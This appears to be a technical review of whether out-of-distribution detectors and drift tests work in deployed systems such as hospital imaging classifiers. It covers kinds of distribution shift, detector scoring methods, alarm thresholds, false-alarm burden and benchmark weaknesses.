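# Whether out-of-distribution detectors work in deployed high-stakes systems

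## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and when has it worked?

An out-of-distribution detector warns when a machine-learning system receives data unlike the data its developers built it on. Such systems learn patterns from past examples, and developers usually measure their accuracy on other examples from the same collection. That accuracy holds for new cases only if they resemble the old ones. Hospitals, carmakers, banks and factories use these systems in conditions that keep changing, and a detector is supposed to alert them when new cases no longer resemble the earlier examples.

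A chest X-ray classifier built before 2020 might score each image for 14 findings, including pneumonia. When patients with COVID-19 began to arrive in March 2020, many of their X-rays showed hazy patches in both lungs, a pattern that had been uncommon. The classifier had no label for the disease and could not answer "none of these", so it still returned 14 scores. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classifier with only two labels may label a new disease "normal". The rest of the caseload also changed, because people with other complaints stayed at home. Radiologists could easily see both changes. When Kore and colleagues later ran a statistical check on stored X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, it raised an alarm, though late, while the classifier's overall accuracy score hardly changed.

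### What counts as out of distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the model. Inputs that resemble that data are called in-distribution. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) strictly defines anomalous inputs in general as those outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that the distribution could never have produced them.

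Real data seldom have such a clear boundary, and researchers disagree about where to draw one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-guided aircraft landing, describes a continuum of interpretations. Some researchers want detectors to flag only new classes, such as a new disease, because a good model should cope with blur or a different scanner. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) takes the broader view, which also counts familiar classes whose appearance has changed. Some changes make the model's output on an image untrustworthy, even if the label happens to be correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more basic objection that many popular detectors, which reuse a classifier's internal features, do not estimate whether an input came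 from a different distribution at all. The broad definition seems more useful for a hospital, since a faulty scanner and a new virus can both lead to a wrong reading.

Engineers of automated vehicles also define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, that they designed the vehicle for. Its boundary differs from the one between in-distribution and OOD inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside its design domain, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images falls inside the domain but may still be OOD for the model.

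### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a change between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. It is a property of many cases, so it can occur even when no single case looks strange. *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome the system predicts.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), changes, but the same input still implies the same outcome. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. It describes a case in which a software update to a mammography machine changed the look of the images. The share of women called back for further tests tripled, although nobody had altered the breast-screening system itself.

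In prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(*Y*) changes, but patients with the disease look the same as before. Guan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a sepsis model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. At a hospital where 20% do, the model may underestimate every patient's risk.

Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), the way inputs relate to outcomes. If doctors revise the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, the same blood result can lead to a different diagnosis from one day to the next. When only this relationship changes, the patients and their test results look the same as before, so a monitor that examines only the inputs cannot detect the change. Neither can one that examines the model's outputs, because those depend only on the inputs.

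Real events mix the three kinds of shift. COVID-19, for example, brought new image patterns and more pneumonia at the same time. Terms also vary between sources. Guan and colleagues call prevalence shift "label shift", while Rotalinti and colleagues call it "target drift". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary uses "data drift" only for changes in the inputs, but Kore and colleagues use it for all three kinds of shift.

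### Ways of watching a system

A per-input detector scores each input on its own and flags the unusual ones. In the COVID-19 case, it might set aside one patient's X-ray for a radiologist to review. It suits what Guan and colleagues call hard failures, where a single corrupted image or extreme laboratory value leads to a confident wrong answer.

A drift test checks whether a recent batch of data plausibly comes from the same distribution as a reference batch. It can detect a doubling in the number of very old patients, even though none of them is unusual individually. However, it needs a batch of data, and it cannot show staff which patient to worry about.

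Performance monitoring tracks a system's error rate by comparing its outputs with true outcomes. It measures what people care about, but Kore and colleagues note that a diagnosis may take days, weeks or months, and that paying experts to label images is often too expensive. Regular audits can also mislead. In one of their examples, a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month to match the proportions among its patients. If those proportions reverse and the audit sample doesn't change, measured accuracy stays the same while real accuracy falls.

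Output monitoring tracks the system's outputs, such as its rate of positive findings, without using data on who was actually ill. A weekly count of women called back would probably have been enough to reveal the mammography problem. But the count would also jump in a real outbreak, when the model might be entirely right.

In vehicles and aircraft, engineers may build an out-of-distribution detector into a runtime monitor, a component that tracks the system while it operates and can issue a warning, hand over control or stop the system.

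### Five conditions for success

A claim that a detector worked in deployment is a claim about a particular episode, and it has five parts:

1. The detector was running at the time.
2. It raised an alarm on a real shift.
3. The shift mattered to the system's results.
4. The alarm came in time.
5. The response was right.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, as some invented cases show. Suppose a researcher runs a detector over last year's scans, and it raises an alarm two days after a harmful scanner fault, early enough for the hospital to have gone back to manual reading. The detector looks excellent in this test, but it was not installed at the hospital when the fault happened.

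Suppose random sampling variation sets off a drift test's alarm in a week when nothing has changed. The engineers check the classifier, find a threshold that someone set wrongly at installation, and correct it before a patient is harmed. The alarm led to a useful correction, even though the test had not detected a shift.

A hospital starts printing a new logo in the corner of its X-rays. A per-input detector flags the images within the hour. Staff compare the model's results on a sample with radiologists' readings, find its accuracy unchanged and carry on. The alarm was correct and the staff responded sensibly, but the change was only detectable. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that property from the other two in its title.

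A detector can raise a correct alarm too late to prevent harm. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory replaces a blood test in January and a sepsis model begins to overestimate risk. The drift test compares one quarter with the next, so it raises no alarm until April. Staff then recalibrate the model correctly, but only after three months in which patients were given unnecessary antibiotics. Small sites are especially prone to such delays. Kore and colleagues used batches of 4,000 images in most of their simulated tests, and a small provider might need months to collect that many.

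Even a correct warning can lead to a bad response. Suppose a detector warns within a day that a classifier is making errors on images from one ward's new scanner, and the IT department shuts the classifier down across the whole hospital. Urgent scans on other wards then go back into the ordinary queue. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the response before deployment, including the immediate action, the assessment of the alert and the eventual repair. Retraining a model can also be the wrong response, even when it seems diligent. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes work on models whose warnings lead doctors to intervene and prevent the predicted harm. The model then appears to have got worse, and retraining it on those outcomes can do damage.

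A detector that raised an alarm every day could meet all five conditions on the one day when something real happened. Any account of a success therefore needs to include the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs, or of quiet periods, on which the detector raises an alarm.

### How much each kind of study can show

Most claims about detectors rest on evidence that could not meet all five conditions even in principle. The kinds of evidence can be ranked roughly by how many of the conditions they can test.

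| Kind of evidence | What researchers or staff do | Conditions it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Mix normal inputs with inputs labelled as OOD, often from another dataset, and score how well the detector separates them | None in full; the OOD inputs may resemble no real shift |
| Replay study | Run the detector over stored real data, after the event | The second; the third if true outcomes are available; the fourth by reconstruction |
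| Silent deployment | Run the system and its detector on live data, but keep the outputs out of decisions | The first four |
| Live service | Use the system in earnest and act on the alarms | All five |

Replay studies have weaknesses besides the missing response. Their designers know when the shift happened, so they can, even unintentionally, choose a batch size and threshold that catch it. They also work with data that has already been collected, converted and cleaned.

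In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out images from their stored collection, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) They then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020 and hid its predictions from the clinicians. Over 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, and at its set threshold the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

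The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A test on the stored collection could not have revealed the problem, because all its images were JPEGs. The researchers found the fault through performance monitoring, not an OOD detector. They compared the model's predictions with what happened to the patients, which they could do at no risk to the children.

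Hospitals still use silent deployment, often calling it "shadow mode". *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British health-service team ran an X-ray system this way before letting radiologists see its results. However, only live use can show how busy staff would respond to an alarm.

Evidence from live systems is scarce. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 distinct records on clinical AI after development, in a search that ran to February 2026, and only 18 studies qualified. Only some of those directly monitored live systems, since the 18 also included silent trials, method studies and work on governance. Most came from rich countries, and the set was weighted towards radiology. El Arab and colleagues caution against reading their categories as a formal hierarchy, and the same applies to the table above, because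 a careful replay study can be more informative than a vague report of success from a working hospital.

### Which cases reach print

The published cases are also a skewed sample, because recalls and incident reports reveal only certain failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's adverse-event database. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. The database offers no way to report covariate shift or concept drift. It collects individual mishaps, and a shift often shows only across many cases. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether anything went wrong.

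A lack of problem reports and safety notices is weak evidence that a device works well. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. For 826 of the devices, it found no problem report in the FDA database and no safety notice from the 18 European countries searched. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

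Published successes come largely from people with a stake in them. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that unsuccessful evaluations of commercial systems may stay unpublished. But in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis, industry-funded studies did not report better results on every measure. They reported that the software detected 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in other studies, but correctly cleared only 86% of intact bones, compared with 90%. This comparison is weak evidence because it included only four industry-funded studies and the margins of error overlap. It also does not cover unpublished evaluations.

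The cases most relevant to detectors are probably the least often published. When an alarm leads a hospital to withdraw a tool before it harms anyone, there is no injury to report and often no recall, and the hospital has little reason to publicize that its software nearly failed. At best, the episode would be recorded as a near miss. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% a near miss. Nobody counts how often each device was in use, either. Collecting more of these reports therefore can't establish a success rate for detectors. That would require studies that define in advance which shifts and alarms they will count, and that publish their results whatever they are.

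## How does a detector decide to raise an alarm, and how often will it be wrong?

Almost every detector reduces its data to one number and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. What that number measures determines which kinds of change the detector can pick up, and the threshold determines how many of those changes it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

### Scores for a single input

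The cheapest per-input detectors reuse the outputs of the classifier they protect. For each class, a classifier computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / [exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + …]

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple detector that raises an alarm when the classifier's largest class probability is low. They expected classifiers to spread their probability more evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar.

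Networks are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but their confidence can still be misleadingly high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, so the detector could tell noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The method did much worse on unfamiliar inputs that were close to the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC on words from blogs was only 0.61.

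Softmax also throws information away. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they don't reflect how large the logits are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, called the energy:

*E* = −ln [exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + …]

An energy-based detector treats high energy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data because it raises the logit of the correct class.

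An invented classifier with three classes (clear lungs, pneumonia and fluid) shows how the two scores can disagree.

| Scan | Logits (clear, pneumonia, fluid) | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8, 3, 1 | 0.992 | −8.01 |
| Ordinary but ambiguous | 1, 7, 7 | 0.499 | −7.69 |
| Unlike the training data | 4, −1, −3 | 0.992 | −4.01 |

For the ordinary scan, exp(8) is about 2,981, exp(3) about 20 and exp(1) about 3, for a total of 3,004. The largest probability is therefore 2,981/3,004, or 0.992, and the energy is −ln 3,004, or −8.01. The unfamiliar scan has the same logits, each lowered by 4, so its largest probability is still 0.992 but its energy rises to −4.01. Suppose the hospital sets one alarm for probabilities below 0.9 and another for energies above −6. The probability alarm goes off for the ambiguous scan, which is normal, but not for the unfamiliar one. The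 energy alarm goes off only for the unfamiliar scan. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images with nearly equal probabilities, 1.0 for the familiar one and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

But the invented numbers make the energy score look better than it is. If the unfamiliar scan contained a pattern that the classifier links strongly with pneumonia, its logits might be 0, 9 and 2, and neither alarm would go off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the similar example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares some feature with one of them. In its tests on 14 image models, detectors based on logits missed more than 60% of OOD images on average when the threshold was set to let 95% of normal images through.

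Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the features of the training examples in each class *j* to find the centre of that class, μⱼ. Their score for a new input with features *z* is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest centre:

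smallest value over all classes *j* of (*z* − μⱼ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − μⱼ)

Here *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature normally varies within a class and how the features vary together. The score uses *S* to measure distance relative to that variation. Suppose a scan lies 2 units from the centre on one feature, which varies independently of the others. This deviation adds 1 to the score if the feature's variance is 4, but 16 if the variance is 0.25.

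This method assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on a trained network and found that it failed. They compared each new input with individual training examples instead. Their detector scales every feature list to length 1 and measures the distance to the *k*-th nearest training example:

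*r* = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

With 50,000 training images, *k* was set to 50, so a single mislabelled or unusual image can't make a strange input look familiar. The user has to store the features of the whole training set, but a search takes only milliseconds.

Neither distance helps if the network never learned the features that distinguish the new input from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks that gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Irrelevant features also add noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but which features were useful depended on the kind of OOD data, which nobody knows in advance.

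A reconstruction detector avoids relying on the classifier's features by using a second network, called an autoencoder. Its encoder, φ, compresses the input into a short code, and its decoder, ψ, tries to rebuild the input from that code. The score is the squared error:

‖*x* − ψ(φ(*x*))‖²

Since the autoencoder was trained only on normal data, it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so it may detect a strange object that the classifier ignores. But some unfamiliar inputs, such as an almost blank image, are easy to rebuild, and some normal inputs are intricate and hard to rebuild. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector with a reconstruction component beat their simple baseline on some tasks but not all.

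An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same task from different random starting points. On familiar inputs the networks should mostly agree, while on unfamiliar ones they may go wrong in different ways. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) measures the disagreement by comparing the probabilities *p*ₘ from each network with the average over all the networks, *q*:

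disagreement = Σₘ KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *q*), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

KL is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose one network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the disagreement is 0.74. If both networks answer 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. So the score can separate a scan that is ambiguous to every network from one on which the networks are guessing differently. It misses any unfamiliar input on which they all make the same mistake. For example, when an ensemble trained on digits was shown letters, its networks agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1.

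### Tests for a batch

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a drift test for one quantity at a time, such as patients' ages. For every age *z*, it takes the share of patients who are that age or younger in the reference batch, *F*(*z*), and in the new batch, *G*(*z*). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

*D* = maximum over *z* of |*F*(*z*) − *G*(*z*)|

If 30% of the reference patients were 50 or younger and 45% of the recent patients are, the gap at that age is 0.15. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as *D* if nothing had changed. Many teams raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

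Applying the test to each variable separately can't detect changes in how the variables are related. For example, a hospital's oldest patients might shift from mostly women to mostly men while the overall mix of ages and sexes stays the same. Separate tests of age and sex would miss this change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole cases. It needs a measure of similarity between two cases, for example exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The statistic is then:

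MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same distribution, patients in one batch resemble patients in the other as much as they resemble each other, and the statistic is close to zero. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, analysts use a permutation test. They pool the two batches, split the cases at random into two new batches and recompute the statistic, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If about 10 of those splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 1%.

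In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on simulated shifts in small images and were surprised to find that MMD did no better overall than many separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. MMD also takes a lot of computation on large batches, because it compares every pair of cases, and it loses power when each case consists of very many numbers. The best results came from black-box shift detection, which needs little computation and tests for changes in the classifier's outputs instead of in the images.

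*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows when black-box shift detection, a formal version of output monitoring, is reliable. Suppose a classifier marks 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones as positive. If 10% of patients are sick, it marks 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of all patients as positive. If 20% are sick, it marks 26%. Lipton and colleagues proved that under pure prevalence shift, the distribution of outputs changes if and only if the distribution of true classes does. Their proof requires that the training data include every class and that the classifier's pattern of right and wrong answers distinguish the classes. A classifier that marked 30% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones as positive would fail the second condition, because it would mark 30% of all patients however many were sick.

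For other kinds of shift, a change in the distribution of outputs proves that the inputs have changed, unless it is due to chance, but the inputs can also shift without affecting that distribution. For example, a new scanner might add as many positives in one group of patients as it removes in another, leaving the total the same. Like other output monitoring, the test can't identify the cause of a change.

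### Choosing the threshold

Researchers often compare per-input detectors by AUROC because they can compute it without choosing a threshold. Suppose three normal scans have scores of 1, 2 and 5, and two OOD scans have scores of 3 and 6. The OOD scan has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a normal scan and an OOD scan, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A hospital still has to choose a threshold to use the detector. A threshold of 5.5 detects one of the OOD scans and raises no false alarms, while a threshold of 2.5 detects both and raises one false alarm.

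A more practical measure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then measures the share of normal inputs that it also flags. Setting a threshold this way requires a supply of OOD inputs, which a benchmark provides. A hospital can't do it if it doesn't know how its inputs will change.

Liu et al. and Sun et al. set their thresholds using only normal data, so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. They then report the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that it wrongly accepts. Confusingly, they call this share a false positive rate (FPR95), because they treat normal inputs as the "positive" class. In one set of tests, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 33%, meaning that it missed about a third of the OOD images while raising false alarms on 5% of the normal ones.

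### Ten unusual scans in ten thousand

Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 scans, 10 of which are OOD. The detector flags 95% of OOD scans and has a false alarm rate of 5%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 OOD scans and about 500 of the other 9,990, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If a radiologist needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 17 hours and finds nine or ten OOD scans.

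This detector is excellent by benchmark standards. If the scores of normal and OOD scans follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. On a benchmark with as many OOD images as normal ones, 95% of its alarms would be real. Its AUROC would also be 0.99 in the hospital, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not an ideal measure when one group is much larger than the other.

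The hospital can raise the threshold, but then it detects fewer of the scans it is looking for. With the same bell curves, the choices look like this:

| False alarm rate | OOD scans detected, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 8.3 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | about 10 | 37% |

Even at the strictest setting, most alarms are false and the detector misses four of the ten OOD scans. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that computer intrusion detectors have the same problem. A 2026 survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, still lists this problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

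A larger share of a hospital's alarms are true when OOD inputs are common. If a broken scanner spoiled 1,000 of the 10,000 scans, the same detector would raise 950 true alarms and 450 false ones. Per-input detectors are therefore more useful during a large shift than for finding isolated OOD inputs, although a drift test might also detect the large shift.

### Delay and repeated testing

Limiting false alarms means a drift test needs more cases before it can detect a change. With a large reference batch and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds roughly 1.36 divided by the square root of the number of new cases. A gap of 0.15, like the one in patients' ages, reaches that threshold at about 82 patients. A gap half as large needs four times as many, about 330. A busy department might see 82 patients in a day, while a small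 clinic with five a week would wait about 16 weeks. Testing smaller batches would not help the clinic, because a gap of 0.15 in a batch of 20 patients could easily arise by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this effect on their simulated shifts. With 10 new images, their best method detected 19% of the shifts. It detected 47% with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the small shifts, though it detected every large one. The number of images required may be quite different for real hospital data, which a later section discusses.

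Very large batches cause the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences detectable. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to be interchangeable. The tests raised an alarm, and the sixes in the training images turned out to lean slightly to the right, which made no important difference to the classifier.

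The more often a test is run, the more false alarms it raises. A hospital that runs one test a week at the 5% level can expect 2.6 false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one. If it tests 20 measurements each week, it can expect 52 a year. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests of one measurement, a p-value must then fall below about 0.1% to raise an alarm, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%. But each test then needs about 170 patients instead of 82 to detect the same gap in ages.

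Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive one case at a time, and they let the hospital check after every case while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. For example, the hospital might want to detect a rise from the usual 18% to 26% in the share of patients its classifier marks as positive. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 26/18 after each positive result, and multiplies it by 74/82 after each negative result. As long as the true rate stays at 18%, these factors average exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If the hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, a theorem of probability guarantees that its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long it keeps checking. If the rate does rise to 26% at the start, the score reaches 20 after about 150 patients on average. A hospital that will accept only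 a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm must wait for a score of 1,000, which takes about 350 patients on average.

This test is slow when the change comes late. Over 1,000 normal patients the score typically shrinks to almost nothing, and after the rise it would need about 900 patients just to climb back to 1. The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") solves this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. CUSUM is one of the control charts that factories have long used to watch production. In a common version, *x*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which week *t*'s figure lies above its usual level, and the running sum is:

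*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5)

The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. If the weekly figure rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the sum grows by about half a unit a week and passes a limit of 5 after about 10 weeks. A plain control chart, which raises an alarm only when a single week is more than three standard deviations from normal, would take 44 weeks on average to detect the same rise.

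Because CUSUM restarts its sum, it will eventually raise a false alarm, so users control the average time between false alarms. With a limit of 5 and a matching sum for falls, standard tables give one false alarm every 465 weeks on average. Lowering the limit to 4 shortens the delay in detecting a real change from about ten weeks to eight, but increases false alarms to one every 168 weeks on average.

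All these figures assume that the hospital knows its normal level and that one week's result doesn't affect the next, and winter flu breaks both assumptions. Rabanser and colleagues left the handling of related successive cases to future work. A control chart also detects changes only in the quantity it plots, so a chart of positive results has the same gaps as any other output monitor.

### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

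Much of the evidence on how people cope with constant false alarms comes from security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detectors often have false alarm rates above 95%. In that field, "false alarm rate" usually means the share of alarms that are false, so the detector in the scan example would have a rate of 98%, even though it flags only 5% of normal scans.

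In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, while four did not. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres and concluded that the tedious work of checking alarms can lead to burnout and eventually desensitize analysts.

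These groups were small and recruited through senior managers, and they described impressions, not measured performance. In an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly about what counts as a false positive. Their interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected something the organization had decided to tolerate, such as an outdated program that an old system still needs. Most of the alarms that people called false positives were benign triggers. If the same is true of hospitals, a more accurate detector would not remove most of the unwanted alarms, because many would be correct reports of harmless changes, such as the new logo on the X-rays.

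The best-known failure of this kind was at the American retailer Target in 2013. Months before attackers stole its customers' card data, the company had installed a $1.6 million detection tool. The tool detected the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed it on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could also have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say such decisions are common because most security operations centres distrust their tools too much to let them interrupt the business. They think similar distrust may explain why the staff ignored the alarm, though one case can't prove it.

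*Cry Wolf* cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent, but notes that few experiments had measured this in security analysts. Workload is a more direct sign of trouble. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts on which analysts never reach a decision. A hospital could track the same figure for its own detectors.

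Analysts can also reduce the number of alarms by writing exceptions into the detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate in rule collections and stay there. In a hospital, an engineer might silence all alarms from one scanner because its new logo keeps triggering them. If that scanner develops a real fault a year later, the detector will still give it a high score, but nobody will receive the alarm.

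## Do good benchmark scores carry over to other data?

Several recent tests suggest that the detectors that do best on a benchmark often don't do well on other data. This is a problem because developers usually choose a detector by its benchmark score, before they know which inputs it will have to catch.

### How researchers build an image benchmark

To test a detector, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and treat that dataset's unused images as normal. They label images from other datasets OOD and measure how well the detector's score separates the two groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel set this pattern with their softmax baseline. In one test, they paired CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with photographs of scenes, and the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.95. In a harder test, they withheld some classes of a dataset from training and used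 those as the OOD inputs. With posts from 15 internet newsgroups as normal and posts from five others as OOD, the AUROC was only 0.75.

When a benchmark takes its in-distribution and OOD images from different datasets, a detector can score well by picking up any difference between them, even an irrelevant one. Images from two websites may differ in sharpness, framing and compression as well as content, and a detector that reacts only to compression could still get an excellent score. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, warn that detectors may exploit such differences even on benchmarks whose designers checked every image. The choice of OOD images is also somewhat arbitrary because, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?*, nobody can draw a random sample of the inputs a classifier might receive in future.

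A detector can fail even when the new data look nothing like the training data. Generative models learn the probability density of the training data, *p*(*x*), and can serve as detectors by flagging inputs to which they assign a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode each color value in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per value on average, while photographs of house numbers needed only 2.39, so the model assigned a higher density to the house numbers. Two other types of generative model gave the same result, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10.

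This result is possible because an input can have a high density without being typical. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image independently followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The image with the highest density would be all zeros, a flat grey. Encoding it would take about 0.72 fewer bits per number than encoding an ordinary image, yet the model would almost never generate anything like it. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the house-number result in a similar way, using the means and variances of the two sets of images, though their analysis covers only a restricted type of model.

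### Familiar objects among the OOD images

Most larger benchmarks use ImageNet-1k as the normal data. Its 1,000 classes make it hard to find photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets. In Places, a set of scenes, 59.5% of the images showed something from an ImageNet class. Some Places categories overlapped with ImageNet classes by definition, such as "hayfield" with "hay". In other cases, an object from an ImageNet class happened to be in the picture.

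ImageNet objects in supposedly OOD test images made detectors look worse than they were, especially detectors built on good classifiers. One such image showed a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognized the oranges, so the benchmark counted the image as a missed detection. A weaker classifier guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector had supposedly missed contained ImageNet objects.

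Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner set, NINCO, and checked each of its 5,879 images themselves. Many detectors still did not consistently beat the softmax baseline. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which also aimed to make comparisons more reliable, tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1k. It also introduced "full-spectrum" tests, which measure both whether a system can handle altered images of familiar things and whether it detects unfamiliar things.

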